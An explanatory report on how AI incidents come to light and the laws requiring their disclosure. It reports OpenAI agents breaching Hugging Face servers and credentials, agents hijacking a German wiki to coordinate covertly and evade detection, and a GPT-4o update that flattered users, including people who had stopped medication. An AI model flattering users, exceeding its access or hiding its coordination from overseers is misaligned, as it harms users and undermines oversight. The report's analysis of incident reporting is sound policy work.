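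In their opinion article, Koch and two co-authors treat the delays as evidence that OpenAI can't police itself. They point out that it disclosed the July breach only after Hugging Face had. That is true, but OpenAI says it made the connection on 20 July, so it could hardly have disclosed the breach first. Their criticism is stronger for the wiki, if Reuters' sources are correct. They also quote chief executive Sam Altman on the disclosures: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

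### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Ordinary users exposed a different kind of flaw, excessive flattery, much faster. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

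In a review published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained why it had released the update. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results over their impressions. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery.

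The sheer number of conversations helped users find the flaw. A tester can easily miss a flaw that appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, but if people hold 100 million conversations a day, it will appear about 10,000 times on the first day. The users also knew which product had flattered them, and OpenAI could replace the model for everyone at once.

But people who enjoy flattery may not complain about it, and the trial users had preferred the flawed version. Milder flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has since developed, in which a model analyzes users' responses to find faults that tests missed. The method depends on users reacting to those faults in some way.

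### Public databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents so that people can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, lets anyone report harm or near harm involving an AI system, and its editors review the reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to collect and summarise news stories. Anyone can read the entries in both, and neither sets developers a deadline.

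The OECD's three entries on the German wiki show the risk of automating this work. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the takeover to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the same event with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting incidents by year from these entries would count one event three times, twice in the wrong year. The databases also rely heavily on journalists, so they mostly record incidents that have already come to light.

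### Duties to report

Laws can require developers to report incidents that no journalist has found. The table compares three of them as they stood in December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from a stolen, altered or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same events as in California | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure |
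| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
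| What the public sees | A yearly anonymous summary, starting in 2027 | A yearly report from the office | No automatic publication |

In California the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive redacted copies. O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

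These laws might not have covered the incidents of 2026. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that no American transparency law did. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody. California's rule on deceptive models requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the reporting duty in a proposed federal law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also exclude anything that happens during structured testing, which is when the breach took place.

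OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies two weaknesses in the EU's rule. The rule's duties begin once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. A separate EU reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Latham & Watkins explain that those reports go to national market surveillance authorities, so this duty would not fill the gap for an unreleased research model.

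### Harm that is hard to trace or undo

Hugging Face could investigate because the agents left a log of their actions. But if a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the resulting illness may look like any other, as the heart attacks caused by Vioxx did. Suppose 100 million people use a model and 800,000 of them (0.8%) would die in a normal year. That total can easily vary by several hundred by chance, so 500 extra deaths from the model's advice would not stand out. To find them, someone would have to read the conversations of people who died, and the developer may be the only one who has those conversations.

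A flaw can keep causing harm after it becomes public. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because it ran the model on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

Incidents also reveal a flaw only after the flaw has caused harm, which is acceptable if the first harm is small. Hugging Face lost control of some servers and credentials, then rebuilt the servers and replaced the credentials. But if the first visible result were an epidemic or the loss of a power grid, a good investigation would do little to help the victims. Developers and regulators therefore have most to learn from failures that hurt nobody. OpenAI had at least three such failures before the breach, and probably none of them met California's definition of a reportable incident.
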